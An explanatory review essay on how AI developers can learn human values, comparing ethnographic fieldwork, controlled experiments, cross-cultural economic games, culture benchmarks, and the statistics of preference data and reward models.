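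An experimenter could fix this case by asking evaluators about their mood, or by randomly assigning them a situation to imagine. But she has to know that mood matters before she can ask about it, and Arzberger and colleagues describe a situation as consisting of a nearly infinite number of factors. They want evaluators to give their reasons, which could reveal factors nobody had thought to ask about. They also cite earlier work in which requiring reasons made people's labels more reliable.

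Arzberger and colleagues argue more broadly that values are "situated". People who share a value can still differ over what it means, how to serve it and what it outranks. Fairness may mean doing the best for whoever is worst off, or treating like cases alike. Even two people who agree on the first meaning may need different policies in different places. A lender should worry most about approving loans that borrowers can't repay, and a hospital about missing a diagnosis. From this claim, they derive eight questions to ask about a training method, such as whether it captures the evaluator's situation and whether it helps users put their values into words. Ordinary preference training does poorly on these questions. In the studies they cite, evaluators agreed only 63 to 77 per cent of the time, and a single reward model hides the disagreement by averaging their judgments.

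Arzberger and colleagues do not treat every situation as unique. They say that factors such as age, gender, culture and location will often identify people with shared values. Kommers and colleagues distrust such lists. A large survey with good demographic questions could recover much of the missing context at far lower cost than fieldwork if Arzberger and colleagues are right, but little of it if Kommers and colleagues are. Researchers could settle the matter for a given question by measuring how much answers vary within each demographic group, then checking whether people's own accounts explain that variation.

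### Thick models of value

Philosophers use "thick" in a different sense. Bernard Williams applied it to concepts such as cruelty and loyalty, which both describe and evaluate. Someone who calls an act cruel reports something about the suffering involved and also condemns the act. "Good" and "wrong" are thin concepts because they evaluate an act but barely describe it. Geertz instead applied the term to accounts of what people do. The description of the boy rehearsing at his mirror is thick in Geertz's sense even though it contains no moral concept. The survey statement "children should be loyal to their parents" contains a thick concept but no thick description.

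In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) draw on both senses. They want to align institutions as well as AI systems with what people value, because values get distorted as they pass from users to companies and markets. A user's wish for meaningful connection becomes engagement in the recommender system, daily active users at the company, and quarterly revenue in the market. They blame the formats used to represent people's values at each step.

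One such format is the preference. If someone puts her career before her relationships, her preference ranking is the same whether she is ambitious or under pressure from others. A ranking also leaves out reasons, such as valuing honesty because it makes trust possible. Economists have tried to correct preferences by excluding choices that people make while addicted or badly informed. Edelman and colleagues reply that the ranking doesn't show which choices to exclude, so the economist needs a separate view of what is good for people.

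More surprisingly, some proponents of open-ended description also criticise plain text. The written instruction "be helpful" doesn't settle whether a chatbot should give a student the answers to a take-home exam. Answers to open questions can also be as uninformative as ticked boxes. When researchers ask people to describe their values in their own words, some reply with political slogans, which may express a considered position or just group membership.

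Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which restrict what can count as a value without choosing the values. They compare this to a grammar, which constrains how people form sentences but not what they say with them. A model might exclude aims, such as acquiring wealth, that only serve other aims. It might require a value to be tied to situations in which people act on it, or to show some evidence of basic fitness, as honesty does by being useful to many people in many settings. Or it might accept a new value only if it improves on an old one. For example, respect for the person one is talking to can improve on honesty by explaining when honesty should give way to tact. Some working methods exist, including moral graph elicitation, in which a language model interviews people about a difficult choice.

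In the daughter's case, a preference record would show that she kept her job, and a text record might contain the statement "family comes first". A thick model might record that she pays attention to whether her father still feels in charge of his own house. That could be more useful to a chatbot, because it bears on choices she hasn't faced yet, such as whether to take over his bills.

The restrictions are less neutral than a grammar, though. Making money may be central to the values of a son who has worked abroad for years to support his family, and somebody has to decide whether his answer passes the filter. Edelman and colleagues list "still mostly theoretical" among the problems with their approach. Their appeal to anthropology is also weaker than it looks, because they want a formal structure from which a machine can reason reliably, while Geertz rejected formal rules as an account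 of culture.

### Alignment one conversation at a time

Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025), in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, set three necessary conditions for a chatbot's replies to fit a user's culture. The model must have an internal representation of a limited cultural context, which the developer chooses to suit the model's purpose. It must be able to produce "thick outputs", replies that reflect things like formality, hierarchy and respect as well as facts. And each reply must respond to the cultural cues and intent in the user's prompt.

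Suppose the daughter writes, "I can't just put him in a home." A model could answer with an accurate list of well-rated care homes nearby. That answer would pass a test of facts about elder care, but the model would have missed that she was describing something she would be ashamed to do. The same words from another user might mean only that the local homes are full.

Orlowski and colleagues conclude that cultural alignment exists only in individual interactions, not in the model itself, because users find the cultural meaning in a reply. A model that gets 90 per cent on a set of cultural questions may still lack depth. They recommend evaluating models with feedback from users of different backgrounds, ethnographic analysis of conversations in real settings, and repeated testing of replies. These methods suit the third condition best. Users can judge whether a reply reflects what they meant,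 but not whether it came from an adequate internal representation or a good guess.

### Twenty culture benchmarks

AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) provide the most systematic evidence against existing tests in *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*. They hand-picked 20 well-known public benchmarks and read them closely, preferring depth to coverage. They sorted the benchmarks by whether each treats culture as knowledge of facts such as foods and holidays, shared preferences, something people perform in particular situations, or a source of stereotypes. Most of the prominent ones treat it as facts or as preferences that a survey can measure.

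They then looked for six flaws. Their summary marks which flaws each of 21 datasets has, one more dataset than they say they reviewed. Adding up the marks gives these totals.

| Flaw | Datasets affected, of 21 |
|---|---|
| Material comes from online platforms whose users are mostly Western, urban and male | At least 19 |
| A few annotators stand for a whole group | 16 |
| Scales or yes/no answers replace moral reasoning | 7 |
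| Countries stand for cultures | 6 |
| The majority's answer counts as correct | 6 |
| Questions lack social and historical context | 4 |

The two most common flaws concern sampling. A survey statistician would object to them as strongly as an anthropologist, and could reduce them by recruiting participants properly, without changing any questions. Missing context, the flaw that matters most to followers of Geertz, is the least common. That count may be too low, because AlKhamissi and colleagues name BBQ and CASA in their text as examples of missing context but don't mark either dataset as having this flaw in their summary. Readers can spot this inconsistency only because the reviewers used fixed categories and marked each dataset, though this method describes the 21 complicated datasets rather thinly.

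Some of the individual findings are still strong. SeaExam puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label. Social Chemistry 101, a collection of everyday social norms, paid people for explanations that showed how they disagree but, according to AlKhamissi and colleagues, then trained models on the most common answers and left the disagreement out.

Since the reviewers chose the benchmarks by hand, the totals don't show how common the flaws are in the field. They also left out several datasets that had partly addressed these flaws, including PRISM and Value Kaleidoscope. They acknowledge that they did not study whether better benchmarks lead to better behaviour in use. Their recommendations include involving social scientists at every stage, letting annotators explain themselves and dissent, recording disputes instead of settling them by vote, and watching models in interactive settings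 that resemble fieldwork.

### Whether "context matters" can be wrong

Apart from the Delhi fieldwork and the benchmark review, this literature consists mostly of arguments. Kommers and colleagues present theirs as a position paper, and the stressed evaluator and the student with the take-home exam are hypothetical. None of these papers tests whether a model trained on preferences and reasons serves people better than one trained on preferences alone. Schmer-Galunder acknowledges in *Anthropology for AI* that anthropology offers a reframing of the alignment problem and "not technical fixes". An open-ended study can also be poor ethnography. *Key points for an ethnography of AI*, a 2024 commentary by anthropologists who study AI, warns that borrowing the method without the right kind of engagement with a field site may distort the results.

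Orlowski and colleagues argue that general-purpose benchmarks are insufficient, yet they end by calling for new benchmarks alongside qualitative checks. These positions are consistent if each new benchmark covers one narrow setting. But by calling for benchmarks, they concede that developers need a test they can run again after the next round of training.

A deeper worry is that "context always matters" can accommodate any result. Someone who holds this view can say that the chatbot missed the context if its advice offends the daughter, and that one conversation shows nothing about the next user if the advice helps her. But a developer has to decide before releasing a model whether it is good enough for people she will never meet. A theory on which no claim about the model could be true or false would not help her make that decision.

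Orlowski and colleagues don't have to accept that conclusion. A drug trial reports how often a drug works, even though the drug works or fails in individual patients. A developer could take a random sample of 200 real conversations from one setting and ask people who know that setting to read each in full and judge whether the reply suited the user. If they approved of 170, the rate would be 85 per cent, give or take about five points. The developer would have controlled the sampling without restricting what users wrote or how the model replied. The rate would still depend on the quality of the judgments, so the developer would also have to report how often the judges agreed with each other.

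The best reply to the worry is that, although "context always matters" rules nothing out, a claim about which fact matters and in which direction can be mistaken. Someone who takes a twitch for a wink may discover his error when he winks back and gets a blank look. Similarly, a fieldworker might conclude that the daughter dreads being seen to abandon her father. If that is right, she should react badly to advice to look at care homes, and less badly if her father has asked to move. A developer can add only the father's request to the prompt, check whether the model's advice changes, and ask people in similar families whether it should have.

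The check is a small controlled experiment, and finding out which fact to vary required fieldwork. Transformer's *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world* recommends a similar order, with benchmarks coming later in development, once it is clear what needs evaluating and why.

Geertz would probably not have been satisfied. Cultural Studies Now (2017) quotes his view that cultural analysis is "intrinsically incomplete", and that turning culture into traits and counting them is a way of escaping this. A developer who tests one fact escapes it in the same way and leaves out most of what the fieldworker learned. The developer could not have used some of it anyway, because a model can't take account of what nobody has told it, and the daughter may never tell the chatbot who answers the phone at three in the morning.

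## Views that combine the two methods or reject both

A fieldworker can find the fact that matters, and a different researcher can vary it in an experiment years later. But some cognitive scientists want realism and control in the same study. Carvalho and Lampinen (2025) argue in *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* that advances in AI have made this much easier. A researcher can now have a program generate lifelike scenes or whole virtual worlds and change one feature at a time.

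They suggest two ways to make an experiment more natural. The researcher can widen the range of a factor she already varies, or add one from ordinary life that might interact with it. Someone who studies whether people find sentences grammatical could move from short sentences to long and varied ones, then add the surrounding text, then compare speech with writing. In the widower's case, the researcher could replace "nearby or abroad" with a dozen real distances, and then add what the neighbours think. A theory has to predict people's behaviour in both the simple and the natural versions.

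Carvalho and Lampinen's one example about morality is the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone sacrifices another person. They cite a study in which people judged the case very differently in virtual reality than when they read about it. The difference is a reason for caution about moral judgements collected from written stories, but it doesn't show which version came closer to what people value, and nobody was in danger in either.

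They think simple experiments can be useful, and they don't ask researchers to reproduce the mix of circumstances found in the world. Brunswik would have objected to an experimenter creating combinations that rarely occur, but they allow it as long as she varies things that do vary in life.

Economists get realism in another way, by running field experiments that randomise one thing in a setting where people are already making real decisions. In the résumé study of racial bias, the employers were filling actual jobs. The economists controlled only what arrived in the post, and employers were free to ring, write or not reply. Similarly, a town could hold a lottery among families with an ailing parent and give the winners a free carer for two afternoons a week. If daughters who won spent the afternoons with their fathers anyway, we would learn something that no rating scale could show, though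 we wouldn't learn why they did it.

### One game in fifteen societies

The best-known attempt to combine experiments with ethnography began with an unexpected result. In 1996, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich found that the Machiguenga, who farm small plots in the Peruvian Amazon, played the ultimatum game very differently from university students. In this game, a researcher gives one player a sum of money, and that player offers a share to a second. If the second accepts, both keep their shares. If the second refuses, neither gets anything. Two people who cared only about money would settle on the smallest possible offer, because the second player would gain by accepting it. But students usually offer half, with an average of 40 to 45 per cent, and they refuse offers of 20 per cent about half the time. Students in Pittsburgh, Ljubljana, Jerusalem and Tokyo had all played in much the same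 way. The Machiguenga offered far less and almost never refused.

Twelve experienced fieldworkers then took the game to 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001) reported the first results, and *“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) gave a fuller account. In all, 564 pairs played once, anonymously, for at least a day's wages. Average offers ranged from 25 per cent among the Quichua of Ecuador to 57 per cent in Lamalera, an Indonesian whaling community. Refusals varied just as much. The table gives some of the 2005 figures, with the local practice that the fieldworkers thought the game resembled.

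| Society | Average offer | Refusals | Local practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamalera, Indonesia | 57% | Not comparable (the researcher made up the offers) | Crews divide each whale by fixed rules |
| Aché, Paraguay | 48% | 0 of 51 | Hunters give up their share and the camp divides the meat equally |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | 43% | 8 of 30 | Large gifts put the receiver in debt |
| Gnau, Papua New Guinea | 38% | 10 of 25 | Same as the Au |
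| Hadza, Tanzania | 33% | 13 of 55 | Hunters share meat reluctantly, for fear of gossip and exclusion |
| Machiguenga, Peru | 26% | 1 of 21 | Families share little with outsiders |

The Au and Gnau results are the hardest to understand from the game alone. Players often offered more than half, and others refused these generous offers about as readily as low ones. Fieldworkers generally tested players and excluded those who hadn't grasped the game, but an economist with only the numbers might have concluded that the players had misunderstood the rules. Ethnographers knew that in these villages, accepting a gift, even an unsolicited one, creates a debt. The giver may demand repayment at an awkward time or in an unwelcome form, such as political support, and the receiver ranks below the giver until the debt is repaid. People there often refuse very large gifts, so someone who turns down 60 per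 cent of the money may be avoiding an obligation.

Knowledge of daily life also helps distinguish the Aché from the Hadza, two foraging peoples who share meat widely and whom a database might put in one category. A successful Aché hunter leaves his catch outside the camp for others to find and avoids any hint of boasting. Hadza hunters sometimes wait until dark to sneak meat home. In the ultimatum game, the Aché offered nearly half and refused nothing, whereas the Hadza offered less and refused often.

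Researchers also needed other experiments to interpret offers in the ultimatum game, because a high offer can come from generosity or from fear of refusal. In the dictator game the second player can't refuse, so that fear can't affect the offer. Orma herders in Kenya gave 31 per cent in this version, the Hadza 20 and the Tsimane of Bolivia 32. These offers were between 60 and 86 per cent of what each group had offered in the ultimatum game. In Ecuador, where the Achuar and the Quichua live together and intermarry, the researcher paired players from the two groups at random. Proposers in both groups therefore faced the same chance of refusal, yet the Achuar offered 43 per cent and the Quichua 25. Fear of refusal could explain this difference only if the two groups had different beliefs about how the same people would respond.

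### Explanations that came after the data

A sceptic can object that an ethnographer who already knows the result will always find a custom to match it. If the Hadza had offered half, their extensive meat-sharing would have explained that just as well. The fieldworkers' descriptions of their methods in the 2005 account strengthen this objection. They held no interviews after the game among the Au and the Gnau or at Lamalera, so the explanations involving debt and whales come from knowledge of the place, not from the players. The researcher among the Aché explained the game by comparing it to the way they share the fat of hunted animals, so he couldn't treat the resemblance as a discovery.

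The statistical explanation has a better claim to have come first. The team had proposed from the start that economic and social organisation would shape offers. They ranked the societies by how much people gain from working with non-relatives and by an index of how far markets and larger institutions enter their lives. The fitted equation is

average offer = 0.261 + 0.021 × (cooperation rank) + 0.012 × (market index).

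For the Machiguenga, with values of 1 and 4.5, the formula gives 34 per cent, against an actual 26. For Lamalera, with 7 and 9, it gives 52 against 57. But the fieldworkers made most of these rankings after they had returned with their results, by standing in a line and swapping places until everyone was satisfied. They call the rankings subjective and say they can't tell whether markets make people fairer or fairer people trade more. The fit also depends on the data and methods used. Henrich and colleagues reported in 2001 that two such rankings explained 68 per cent of the variation between societies, but the 2005 figure was 47 per cent, with a broader market index, some revised averages and a statistical adjustment.

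Both percentages describe averages for whole societies. A person's society accounted for only about 12 per cent of the variation in individual offers, and age, sex, wealth and schooling predicted little of the rest. This is some evidence against Arzberger and colleagues' hope that such factors will often identify people with shared values. A chatbot given a user's country and age would still have little basis for predicting what she would offer, let alone what she would do for her father.

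The Orma provide the best answer to the sceptic. In another game, players contributed to a common pot, which the researcher enlarged and divided equally. The Orma themselves at once called it "the harambee game", after the collections their villages hold for schools and roads. Researchers can check this comparison, because the Orma expect richer households to give more to a harambee. Richer players did give more in this game, but they didn't offer more in the ultimatum game, which nobody had likened to a harambee.

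Even that evidence is thin, because only 24 people played the harambee game and wealth predicted behaviour in just one of the 12 data sets in which Henrich and colleagues tested for it. With 12 independent tests at the usual 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 46 per cent. They might have answered the sceptic properly by asking each fieldworker to write down, before anyone played, what people would offer and which offers they would refuse. A developer who wants to combine the two methods can easily do the same. She can choose a place where somebody has already done long fieldwork, collect the fieldworker's sealed predictions, run a simple closed task, and interview the players afterwards.

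She should also ask what the task has measured. The people of Lamalera may be more generous in general, or the game may have reminded them of one situation with its own rules. In studies that Henrich and colleagues cite, students contributed less when researchers presented the same game as an investment than when they presented it as a contribution to a social event. If a task mainly reminds players of a local rule, the result may not apply even to other parts of their lives.

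### A statistical case against copying people

Researchers who run experiments and those who do fieldwork both expect to learn what an AI should do by observing people. Julian Rodemann, a statistician in Munich, and four colleagues dispute this in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment*. They define empirical alignment as making a system act in line with observed human behaviour, and they oppose doing so during training, before release. Their main example is training on people's comparisons of replies.

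Some of their reasons are familiar from survey research. The people a developer samples may not be the people she wants to learn about, and those who decline to answer may differ from those who agree. Suppose half of all adult children with an ill parent are exhausted, and 30 per cent of the exhausted ones, but 70 per cent of the others, say that duty should come before a career. The true figure is 50 per cent. If a fifth of the exhausted and three-fifths of the others reply, the survey will show 60 per cent, and sending out more questionnaires won't correct the error. People also tend to agree with statements or choose the first option in a list, which distorts the results, and a question may cover only part of the idea it is meant to measure. If important influences are missing from the data, age or sex may seem to matter more than it does.

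Other grounds concern what developers do with the data. If a developer uses evaluators' choices to decide what the system should aim at and then to train it, her results will look more certain than they are, a problem statisticians call selective inference. Correlations can also be mistaken for causes, as when a link between race and occupation in the data leads a system to discriminate. And a system can influence the preferences it learns from. A daughter who has read a hundred chatbot replies about "setting boundaries" may come to judge the next reply by that standard, and the developer will then record a preference that the chatbot helped to create.

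Controlled experiments deal with only some of these problems. Random assignment separates causes from correlations, but it doesn't bring in the people who refused to take part. Rodemann and colleagues make an exception for experimental methods on that first point. A fieldworker may notice the influence that the survey left out, but she can work only with families who let her in, and her presence changes them too.

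Rodemann and colleagues' broadest argument is that AI systems trained on people will miss whatever people can't perceive or don't find useful, just as astronomers can observe only a universe in which observers could arise. This matters for a system meant to make scientific discoveries. The argument is less convincing for the study of human values, because a developer who wants to know what people value is right to sample only people.

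### Putting principles first

Rodemann and colleagues also argue that people are fairly good at stating principles of rational choice but bad at following them. One such principle, transitivity, says that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Suppose the daughter would rather have her father move in with her than hire a carer, would rather hire a carer than use a care home, and would rather use a care home than have him move in. Someone could charge her a small fee for each switch until she was back at her original choice with less money. Studies repeatedly find that people make circular choices like these, even when they accept the principle, so a system that copies their choices will also copy the inconsistencies.

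A group's majority preferences can be circular even when each member's ranking is consistent. If three evaluators rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into one collective ranking while meeting a few mild fairness conditions.

Rodemann and colleagues therefore want developers to train systems on principles stated in advance, which they call prescriptive alignment. Written "constitutions" for chatbots are one example. Another is a questioning procedure that applies transitivity. Once the daughter has ranked moving in above a carer and a carer above a home, the program infers that she ranks moving in above a home and never asks. For groups, they suggest using information beyond the rankings, such as how strongly each person holds a preference.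 Developers may still use observed behaviour after training, when people inspect explanations of what the system does and correct it.

One test of the idea compared two methods of producing text from the same language model. The method called DoubleExp scored higher on resemblance to human writing, by 87.2 to 82.8. Its rival, contrastive search, scored higher on a measure of coherence and lack of repetition, by 89.7 to 82.2. Human ratings matched the second result. On coherence, 48 per cent favoured contrastive search, 16 per cent favoured DoubleExp, and the rest were ties.

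A stated standard beat imitation, but Rodemann and colleagues know this only because they asked people which text was better. The coherence score also depends on observation, since it uses the probabilities of another language model, which learned from human writing. The test is also about prose quality, where most people want roughly the same thing. Transitivity may well have wide agreement, as Rodemann and colleagues claim, but the split in the German survey answers suggests that the duty to care for a parent does not. Someone would have to choose the principle, and would probably justify the choice with evidence about what people value.

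The most useful part of their advice for a developer choosing a method today is to write down her assumptions. Before training on anyone's answers, she can record whom she wanted to reach, who is missing, and what she assumes about them. She can also state which principles she won't let the data override, and set aside some of the human evidence to check the result.

### A field without a definition

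Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, think the problem starts before anyone collects data. To find out what value alignment researchers mean by values, they started from four influential papers and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. They sorted these by number of citations, discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing, and kept 94.

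The team scored each paper on 13 questions, such as whether it defines values, whether it treats them as measurable, and whether it treats them as able to change. Nearly every question offered two answers plus "not applicable". Two team members read each paper and discussed many, but not all, of their disagreements. The team added the question about definitions after the first draft, when they noticed how few papers defined values.

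Smart and colleagues found that 79 per cent of the 94 papers neither define nor describe values, while 90 per cent treat them as measurable. Most (82 per cent) use preferences as a substitute for values, and 91 per cent don't say whose values they mean. Only 29 papers say how many people rated a model's answers, and the number was usually below 100. Some studies replace human participants entirely with language models. Smart and colleagues call this "alignment without humans", and it should worry experimenters and ethnographers equally.

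The sample partly explains the emphasis on preferences. Three of the four starting papers have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in their titles, and papers that cite them will tend to use the same technique. Researchers who train systems on written principles, or who study values without training anything, were less likely to be included.

The scoring is also less reliable than the round figures suggest. Two readers agreed about 75 per cent of the time on whether a paper defines values, but if both had answered "no" at random for 79 per cent of the papers, they would have agreed about 67 per cent of the time (0.79² + 0.21²). They agreed 53 per cent of the time on whether a paper's account of values was thick or thin. Smart and colleagues put overall agreement at around 85 per cent, but the items in their table average about 70. The higher figure may describe the scores after discussion.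 Smart and colleagues admit that the questions were hard to reduce to two or three answers, and they collected notes and quotations alongside the scores. Most of these papers probably lack a definition, but 79 per cent is a rough estimate.

A developer may reply that she doesn't need a definition. One of the four starting papers says its model was aligned to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly the team's own labellers and researchers, and not to "human values". That claim is modest and clear, but a problem arises when a company sells the resulting model as value-aligned. Smart and colleagues say that the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models for its archives based on such a claim, without independent evaluation.

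They don't supply the missing theory, but they point to the anthropologist David Graeber, who distinguished several senses of "value". In the economic sense, a thing's value is what people will give up for it, which for the daughter might be a year's wages. In the sociological sense, values are ideas of what is good or proper, such as her idea of what a daughter owes. Experiments that make people trade one thing for another suit the economic sense, while interviews and fieldwork better suit the sociological one. So this view sides with anthropology but doesn't settle on a method. It implies that the developer should write down which sense she means and whose values she is after, then choose a method to match.

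Smart and colleagues object to training AI on people's choices, and so do Rodemann and colleagues, but for nearly opposite reasons. Rodemann's group thinks people's choices fall short of the principles of rational choice. Smart's group thinks those principles describe fictional people, and that building them into AI narrows what can count as a value. Rodemann's procedure would prevent the daughter from expressing circular preferences, whereas an anthropologist would ask her about them. A developer could show her all three answers together. If she called one a slip and changed it, the principle that preferences shouldn't be circular would have helped her. But she might explain that the care home made her think of her father's pride, the carer of the cost, and moving him in of her marriage. A consistent ranking would then have left out most of what she had to say.

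## What can be inferred about values from data collected without control

Reward models usually assume that preferences form a consistent ranking. Most developers train them with the Bradley-Terry model, the formula introduced earlier that turns the gap between two replies' scores into the probability that a rater prefers one to the other. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952 to rank things that people compare two at a time. Solving it for the scores gives r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of comparisons with B that A wins. Only the gaps matter, because adding ten points to every reply to a question leaves the probabilities unchanged. The gaps also add up. If A leads B by one point and B leads C by one, A leads C by two and should win 88 per cent of the time. So no set of scores can reproduce the daughter's circular preferences about her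 father's care. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) lists such cycles among the ways the model can be wrong.

Developers see which reply won each comparison but not the scores, so they train a neural network to estimate them. The loss for each comparison is −ln P, where P is the probability the network assigned to the reply that won. The loss is 0.31 if that probability was 73 per cent and 1.31 if it was 27 per cent. The developers adjust the network until the total loss stops falling, at which point its predicted win rates fit the observed ones about as well as they can. A reply can get a high score for any reason that made it win.

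### A thousand comparisons

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 comparisons of replies to messages like the daughter's. Each user has said what she wants, such as keeping her job, and one of the two replies respects that wish. In 900 of the pairs, that reply is also the longer one, perhaps because working around the job takes a few extra sentences. The raters skim, ignore the wish, and pick the longer reply 80 per cent of the time.

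The honouring reply still wins 720 of the 900 pairs in which it is longer, and 20 of the 100 in which it is shorter. Its 740 wins, or 74 per cent, give it a lead of about one point on the Bradley-Terry scale. These raters favour longer replies and ignore the user's wish, but because the honouring reply was usually the longer one, a developer who looked only at the overall figure would conclude that they care a good deal about users' wishes. If she had written the replies herself and made the honouring one longer in 500 pairs and shorter in the other 500, it would have won 400 and 100 of them. That is 50 per cent, as expected from raters who ignore the wish.

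The developer could have found this out without an experiment, since anyone can count the words in a reply afterwards. Let a be the points a reply gains by honouring the wish and b the points it gains by being longer. When the reply that honours the wish is longer, it wins 80 per cent of the time, so a + b = ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. When it is shorter, it wins 20 per cent of the time, so a − b = −1.39. The only solution is a = 0 and b = 1.39. The uncontrolled data give the right answer because the developer could measure length and because the reply that honoured the wish was the shorter one in some pairs.

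Without those 100 conflicting pairs, she would have only the equation a + b = 1.39. That equation would exactly fit raters who care only about the wish, raters who care only about length, and raters who love having the wish honoured (a = 3) but dislike long replies (b = −1.61). A million more comparisons of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of the sum but would not show how it divides between a and b. Frauen and colleagues call this a failure of identifiability, meaning that the data and the stated assumptions do not determine a unique answer.

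Real datasets often fall between these cases, with a few conflicting pairs. If there were only ten such pairs and the reply that honoured the wish won two, the developer couldn't be confident that raters ignored the wish, because raters who gave the wish and length equal weight would produce two wins or fewer about 5 per cent of the time.

### Length in real preference data

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) gathers published evidence that people's preference judgements favour longer and more flattering replies. Replacing comparisons with a checklist doesn't avoid the problem. In one study the paper cites, items that reward a reply for containing something carried 90.2 per cent of the checklist's weight, and replies that met those items tended to be longer. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold text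 as other features that can sway reward models.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) compares reward models on school mathematics questions, whose answers can be made longer or shorter without becoming wrong. An older model favoured wordy answers, while some of the best recent ones penalised them. According to work that *Reward Bias Substitution* cites, two methods of correcting for length weakened the link between length and score but made the reward model less accurate overall. They also more than doubled its failures on questions where people preferred the longer reply.

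People sometimes want long answers. A daughter who asks how to apply for a carer's allowance may want every step, but she probably doesn't want twelve paragraphs when she asks whether she is a bad person. So a developer who finds that length drives raters' choices still doesn't know whether to remove its influence.

### What passive collection assumes

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat each comparison as a small medical trial. The question and the two replies are the treatment, and the rater's choice is the outcome. Each rater has a choice she would make for every possible pair, but we see only her choices for the pairs she was shown. To predict the others from passively collected data, a developer can rely on three assumptions:

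- **Consistency:** the recorded choice is the one the rater would make when given that pair.
- **Unconfoundedness:** which pairs a rater judges has nothing to do with how she would choose.
- **Positivity:** every combination of question and replies had some chance of appearing.

Positivity cannot realistically hold for text, because almost no possible reply ever appears in the data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace it with two weaker assumptions. The first is that a manageable set of features, such as length or truthfulness, captures everything in the text that affects people's choices. The second is that every combination of those features has a chance of occurring. In the worked case, the 100 conflicting pairs satisfied the second assumption. Together the assumptions are sufficient but not strictly necessary, and data from several settings might let a developer assume less.

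Unconfoundedness fails easily when users write their own questions. For example, if doctors ask about obscure conditions and like the jargon-filled replies they get, a reward model that isn't given information about who was asking may learn to favor jargon. Frauen and colleagues point out a similar problem with logs of which model answered which question. If a company sends its hardest questions to its largest model, that model may look worse than it is.

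To see how much correlated features matter, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used UltraFeedback, a public dataset of replies scored for truthfulness and instruction-following. They generated preferences with a formula that weighted truthfulness at one quarter and instruction-following at three quarters. They then hid the scores and trained reward models on sets of 15,000 pairs that differed in how strongly the two features correlated. Random guessing would identify the preferred reply half the time.

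| Correlation in training | Accuracy on new pairs of the same kind | Accuracy on pairs where the features conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The middle column is the worrying one because developers normally test a reward model on held-out pairs from the same source, and that test would have given them almost no warning. The correlation between the features in the full UltraFeedback dataset is 0.63. If the features follow a bell curve, they conflict in a share of pairs equal to 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation. That is half the pairs when ρ is 0, about 30 per cent at 0.6 and 14 per cent at 0.9.

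Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's other experiment dealt with differences between raters. One part of the HH-RLHF preference dataset contains requests for help and judgements of how helpful the replies were. The other contains attempts to provoke harmful replies and judgements of how harmless the replies were. Earlier researchers had added artificial labels for how each group of raters would have judged the other's material. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar varied how often the type of question matched the rater's aim in the training data, then tested the models on mismatched cases. When half the training cases matched, a plain reward model was right 60.0 per cent of the time, and a model designed to discard clues about the rater's aim was right 63.7 per cent of the time. When 90 per cent matched, the figures were 55.9 and 58.9 per cent. When all of them matched, they were 54.9 and 53.5 per cent.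 The second model was more accurate than the plain one only when the training data included some mismatched cases.

No person chose between replies in the UltraFeedback experiment, and the mismatched labels in the HH-RLHF experiment were synthetic. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also gave the models each rater's objective, which a developer usually doesn't know. The results are therefore good evidence of how reward models respond to entangled data, but weaker evidence of how far people's real judgements are entangled.

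They advise developers to stop collecting preferences passively. A developer should generate two replies that differ in a single feature, concentrate on cases where the reward model's predictions are least certain, and balance the features across demographic groups. They regard randomly assigning questions and replies to a representative population as the gold standard. In the daughter's case, however, this could mean that a 25-year-old with healthy parents judges the replies to her message. That person's choice would be unconfounded, but it might be less useful than the choice of someone who had really asked the question. A developer could instead leave users' questions alone and randomise only the features of the replies. This would show how those features affect people asking their own questions, but not how one group would judge the replies to another group's questions.

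### Tying values to surface features on purpose

Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) built a test, the *Deep Value Benchmark*, around a perfect confound. In their example, a health assistant watches a patient choose doctors who take time to explain treatments, all of whom happen to be family doctors. The assistant might learn that the patient values having a say in her treatment, or only that she likes family doctors. To find out which, one could offer a choice between a surgeon who explains everything and a family doctor who doesn't.

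The benchmark does this with 11 values, such as keeping promises, avoiding harm and respecting tradition, and 20 pairs of surface preferences, such as formal or informal address. A language model reads 5, 20 or 40 examples in which a user always prefers, say, a formal assistant that avoids harm to an informal one that acts justly. It then predicts whether the user would choose an informal assistant that avoids harm or a formal one that acts justly. The score is the share of predictions that follow the value, so random guessing would score 0.50.

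Nine now-superseded models from OpenAI, Google and Meta averaged 0.30 over about 105,000 answers, and every model scored below 0.50. The smaller version of a model scored higher than the larger one in three of five comparisons. Tradition was the only value with an average above 0.50 (0.51), followed by universalism at 0.42. The number of examples made almost no difference, which is expected because 40 perfectly confounded examples contain no more information about which feature matters than five do.

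The examples fit both predictions equally well, so a model that follows the surface feature hasn't made a logical error, and its score is hard to read as a measure of competence. The test measures which prediction a model favors when the data support both. Ashkinaze and colleagues call the design a worst case and accept that the value-based answer isn't always the reasonable one. They suggest that differences between models may be more informative than the raw scores.

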